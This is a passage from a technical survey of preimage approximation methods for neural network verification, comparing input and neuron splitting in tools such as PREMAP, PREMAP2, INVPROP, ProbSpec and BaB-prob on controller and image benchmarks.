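An outside approximation uses upper bounds instead, and the tuning shrinks the polytope. In the example, setting both slopes to 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1, so every input with y ≤ 1 has x1 ≤ 0.5. That region has an area of 3, which gives a coverage of 1.09 without any split.

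To score an input, PREMAP halves the region along it and computes both new polytopes. It could then count the sampled points inside them, but early in a run there may be none. If the output set in the example were y ≤ 0.25, cutting either input would leave every polytope empty, although y is 0 on a quarter of the square. PREMAP therefore uses a smoothed volume:

(V/N) · Σ [σ(smallest lower bound, first half) + σ(smallest lower bound, second half)],

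where V is the region's volume, σ is the sigmoid, and the sum runs over N sampled points. A point just outside a polytope still adds to the score, so PREMAP can recognise a cut that brings the polytope closer. The first version of the tool, which Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, describe, used the plain volume. On three controllers, smoothing reduced the number of polytopes in inside approximations by 44 per cent on average and the time by 51 per cent.

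The score for neurons is much simpler. PREMAP runs the sampled points through the network and picks the unstable neuron whose boundary divides them most evenly. This needs no new bounds, but it doesn't measure how much volume the split would gain.

PREMAP uses either input splitting or neuron splitting throughout a run, although the PREMAP paper's abstract mentions splitting on "input features and neurons". The user chooses which one before the run. The paper advises basing the choice on the number of inputs, as is usual.

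### Results with input splits

On a parking task with two inputs and 20 neurons, an exact method took 3,175 seconds on average and produced 13 polytopes. PREMAP took about 1.1 seconds and produced four, whether it approximated the preimage from inside or outside. On a vertical collision-avoidance system with 21 neurons per network, the exact method took 6,363 seconds, while PREMAP took 11 seconds from inside and 1 second from outside. PREMAP's target coverage was 0.9 from inside and 1.1 from outside, so it was solving an easier problem than the exact method.

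INVPROP, by Kotha and colleagues, is a closer rival and also splits inputs. It uses the output condition to tighten the ranges of the inner neurons, much as CORA does with unsafe outputs. On the parking task, INVPROP was faster and tighter for outside approximations, and PREMAP was faster and tighter for inside ones. On larger controllers, PREMAP usually did much better. For a lunar lander, it reached an inside coverage of 0.76 with 12 polytopes in 8 seconds, while INVPROP needed 256 polytopes and 325 seconds. INVPROP's one advantage on these controllers was a tighter outside approximation for Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with a coverage of 1.12 against PREMAP's 1.24, but it took 225 seconds compared with 6 for PREMAP.

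*PREMAP* attributes the lead to choosing regions and cuts well, and suggests combining these choices with INVPROP's tighter ranges. The combination seems worth trying, since the two ideas don't conflict.

### Results with neuron splits

PREMAP splits neurons on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons. In the hardest test, every pixel could change by up to 0.09 of its full range. PREMAP covered 0.165 of the preimage after 507 seconds without multipliers for the split conditions, and 0.751 after 366 seconds with them. When pixels could change by up to 0.07, both versions reached the target coverage of 0.75, but the multipliers reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40.

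For outside approximations, the best multipliers were almost always close to zero. *PREMAP* suggests that the objective is too flat to optimise. But for a split in the first layer, zero is the best value in either direction if the other neurons' ranges stay fixed. A multiplier corrects a worst-case bound for inputs on the wrong side of the split, but the polytope already excludes those inputs, and the multiplier only loosens the bound at the rest. Any gain must come from deeper neurons, where the multiplier can also change which relaxations the bound uses.

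High coverage does not prove robustness. α,β-CROWN failed to decide one MNIST problem with changes of up to 0.04 in 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100 per cent coverage after 3 seconds. The coverage figure comes from sampled points, which could easily miss a tiny region of counterexamples.

### Comparing the two kinds of split

*PREMAP* compares its two modes on three controllers, each with a small input region and a target coverage of 0.75.

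| Task | Inputs | Input splits | Neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 3 polytopes, 4.2 s | 106 polytopes, 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 36 polytopes, 35.1 s | 134 polytopes, 14.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (formation flying) | 8 | 2 polytopes, 3.6 s | 226 polytopes, 34.9 s |

Input splits always needed far fewer polytopes than neuron splits. According to the paper, this is because one input split can make several neurons stable at once. On Lunarlander, however, neuron splits were more than twice as fast, because scoring eight inputs means computing 16 new polytopes at every step.

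The comparison slightly favors input splits because PREMAP chooses which input to split by how much volume the split would gain, but chooses neurons only by how evenly they divide the samples. The result therefore depends on the scoring rules as well as the type of split.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up tool, PREMAP2, which splits only neurons. It replaces the even-division score with a weighted mix of four measures of relaxation error. One is the largest gap in the triangle relaxation, and the other three also account for the neuron's weight in the output bound. In tests of random combinations of scores, even division was associated with slower progress.

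The next table gives results for larger input regions on the same three tasks. The first column comes from *PREMAP* and the other two from Björklund and colleagues, who set a ten-minute limit.

| Task | PREMAP, input splits | PREMAP, neuron splits | PREMAP2, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.76 in 31 s, 66 regions | 0.27 at the limit | 0.78 in 21 s, 16 regions |
| Lunarlander | 0.75 in 76 s, 97 regions | 0.49 at the limit | 0.75 in 30 s, 172 regions |
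| Dubinsrejoin | 0.75 in 183 s, 211 regions | 0.00 at the limit | 0.47 at the limit |

On Cartpole, neuron splits went from failing to needing fewer regions than input splits, even though the network has only four inputs. On Dubinsrejoin, whose network has 512 neurons instead of 128, input splits still did much better. The times were measured on different machines, and PREMAP2 has other improvements, so the better score doesn't explain the whole improvement. But in an ablation on image networks, the new scores helped more than any other change, and the table shows how much a poor score can distort a comparison between the two kinds of split.

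### Larger images

PREMAP2 also makes better use of each neuron split. It carries the neuron's sign condition back to earlier layers and to the input box, using the same one-input-at-a-time rule as CORA and Clip-and-Verify. It draws new samples when a region has too few left. If all the samples fall on one side of a neuron's boundary, it fixes that neuron without a full round of bounding.

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on traffic-sign images in which a small patch could take any colours. They compared it with PREMAP and with ProbSpec, the input-splitting tool from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). On a fully connected network, PREMAP2 reached an inside coverage of 0.9 within ten minutes in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for PREMAP and 29 per cent for ProbSpec. On a convolutional network, the figures were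 70, 36 and 13 per cent, respectively.

Each image has 3,072 inputs, but only the 27 to 108 inputs in a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels vary. ProbSpec completed about one in twenty of the cases that needed splitting. Input splitting can evidently become impractical for this task well before the number of varying inputs reaches the hundreds.

### Keeping the pieces separate

After an input cut, the two boxes share only a face, so their polytopes don't overlap and the tool can add their volumes. Splitting a first-layer neuron works just as well because its boundary is flat in the input space. A deeper neuron's boundary bends, so the polytopes for its two sides may overlap.

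PREMAP therefore replaces the bent boundary with a plane where a linear function is zero. *PREMAP* states that any linear function between the neuron's lower and upper bounds can be used. Such a plane keeps the pieces disjoint, but it doesn't guarantee that an inside approximation stays inside the preimage.

The second-layer neuron z3 = y - 0.5 from earlier sections lies between x1 - 0.5 and x1 + 1.5. The plane where the lower bound equals zero cuts the square at x1 = 0.5. To the left of this plane, the tool would treat z3 as inactive, with an output of 0. But at the input (0, 1), which is on that side, z3 is active and its output is 0.5. If the output set allowed at most 0.25, the tool could wrongly include that input in the preimage.

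A safe inside approximation needs both bounds, which leave z3's phase undecided in three quarters of the square. The approximation must exclude that area until the earlier neurons have been split. A safe outside approximation must include the area in both pieces, so the pieces overlap.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits neurons to check whether a random input satisfies a property with at least a given probability. To handle the boundary, its lower limit on the probability counts only inputs where the linear bounds guarantee both the neuron's phase and the property. The probability that an input falls in the undecided area is the neuron's "uncertainty level", which is 0.75 for z3 if all inputs are equally likely. The paper tests two rules for choosing which neuron to split. The first splits the layers in order, as in LayerSAR, which keeps the uncertainty level at zero. The second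 uses BaBSR's scores but skips neurons whose level is above 0.01. The first rule did better on fully connected image networks and the second on convolutional ones.

### Proving that a share of the inputs qualifies

A tool can use an inside approximation to prove that at least a fraction p of the input box leads to the chosen outputs. It adds up the volumes of the polytopes and checks whether the total is at least p times the volume of the box. *PREMAP* proves that this check is sound with input splits, and sound and complete with neuron splits. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the approximation equals the preimage, so if the total is still too small, the property is false.

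In the example, y ≤ 1 holds on exactly 68.75 per cent of the square. Splitting z1, and then z2 in both halves, gives the exact preimage and settles the question for every p. Input cuts always miss a sliver near (0.5, 0.5) and another near (0.5, -0.5), where a neuron's boundary meets the edge of the preimage, so they never prove the full 68.75 per cent. They also can't disprove a claim of 70 per cent, because an inside approximation gives only a lower limit on the preimage's volume. An outside approximation would make this possible, since the claim is false if even the larger volume is below 70 per cent.

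These guarantees require exact volumes. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues computed the exact volume once the sampled estimate reached the threshold. The procedure in *PREMAP* checks only the estimate, although its soundness proof still refers to the exact volume. The difference matters for two of the three reported proofs, which found a share of 90.0 per cent against a threshold of 90.

An exact split can also conceal sampling error. On a network with two hidden neurons, PREMAP2 split both, and its inside and outside estimates for one group of people agreed at 0.695. Björklund and colleagues report that this figure varied by about 0.015 between runs. ProbSpec's input splits left a gap from 0.678 to 0.688, which is narrower than the variation in PREMAP2's answer.

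Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with ProbSpec on benchmarks from the 2025 competition, using random noise, a required probability of 0.95 and a two-minute time limit. The table shows the share of problems each tool decided. BaB-prob's figures are for the better of its two rules.

| Test | Inputs | ProbSpec, input splits | BaB-prob, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 2 to 5 | 92% | 100% |
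| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| collins-rul-cnn | 400 to 800 | 94% | 97% |
| cora (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 17% | 59% |

The results mostly follow the usual rule, but neuron splits did better on cersyve despite its few inputs, and the two tools performed almost equally on collins-rul-cnn despite its hundreds of inputs. On the yes-or-no version of ACAS Xu, the two kinds of split had also performed about equally. The large gap here may come from computing a probability instead, since a probability depends on many regions that a worst-case proof could discard early. This is only a guess, because the tools also differ in other ways.

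### Could one run use both?

No published preimage method seems to choose between input and neuron splits during a run. PREMAP supports both but fixes the choice in advance, PREMAP2 splits only neurons, and INVPROP and ProbSpec split only inputs. PREMAP2 comes closest because its neuron splits can shrink the input box, but it never splits the box directly.

Other recent work avoids choosing a split by accepting probabilistic guarantees. Marzari and colleagues train decision trees on sampled inputs and keep the boxes in which every sample qualifies. Where necessary, they then test each box with more random points. If 459 random points all qualify, at least 99 per cent of the box does too, with 99 per cent confidence. The boxes may therefore contain some inputs that do not qualify. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a strategy inspired by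 approximate preimage methods while training a network, also with probabilistic guarantees.

A search for preimages could also mix input and neuron splits. Akinwande and colleagues define a subproblem generally, as a part of the input region plus a set of fixed phases, and this definition would suit preimages too. Both kinds of split could be compared by volume. PREMAP could shortlist a few neurons by relaxation error, compute the two polytopes for each, and compare their smoothed volumes with those of the input cuts. In the example, PREMAP would choose z1 if it compared plain volumes, at 1.33 against 1.

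The main obstacle to a mixed search is computing time. Scoring inputs by volume was already slow with eight inputs, and *PREMAP* notes that scoring 784 pixels this way can exceed a graphics processor's memory. A mixed search would therefore need a shortlist of inputs too. To remain complete, as neuron splitting is, it would also need to limit consecutive input splits and safely handle the bent boundaries of deeper neurons.
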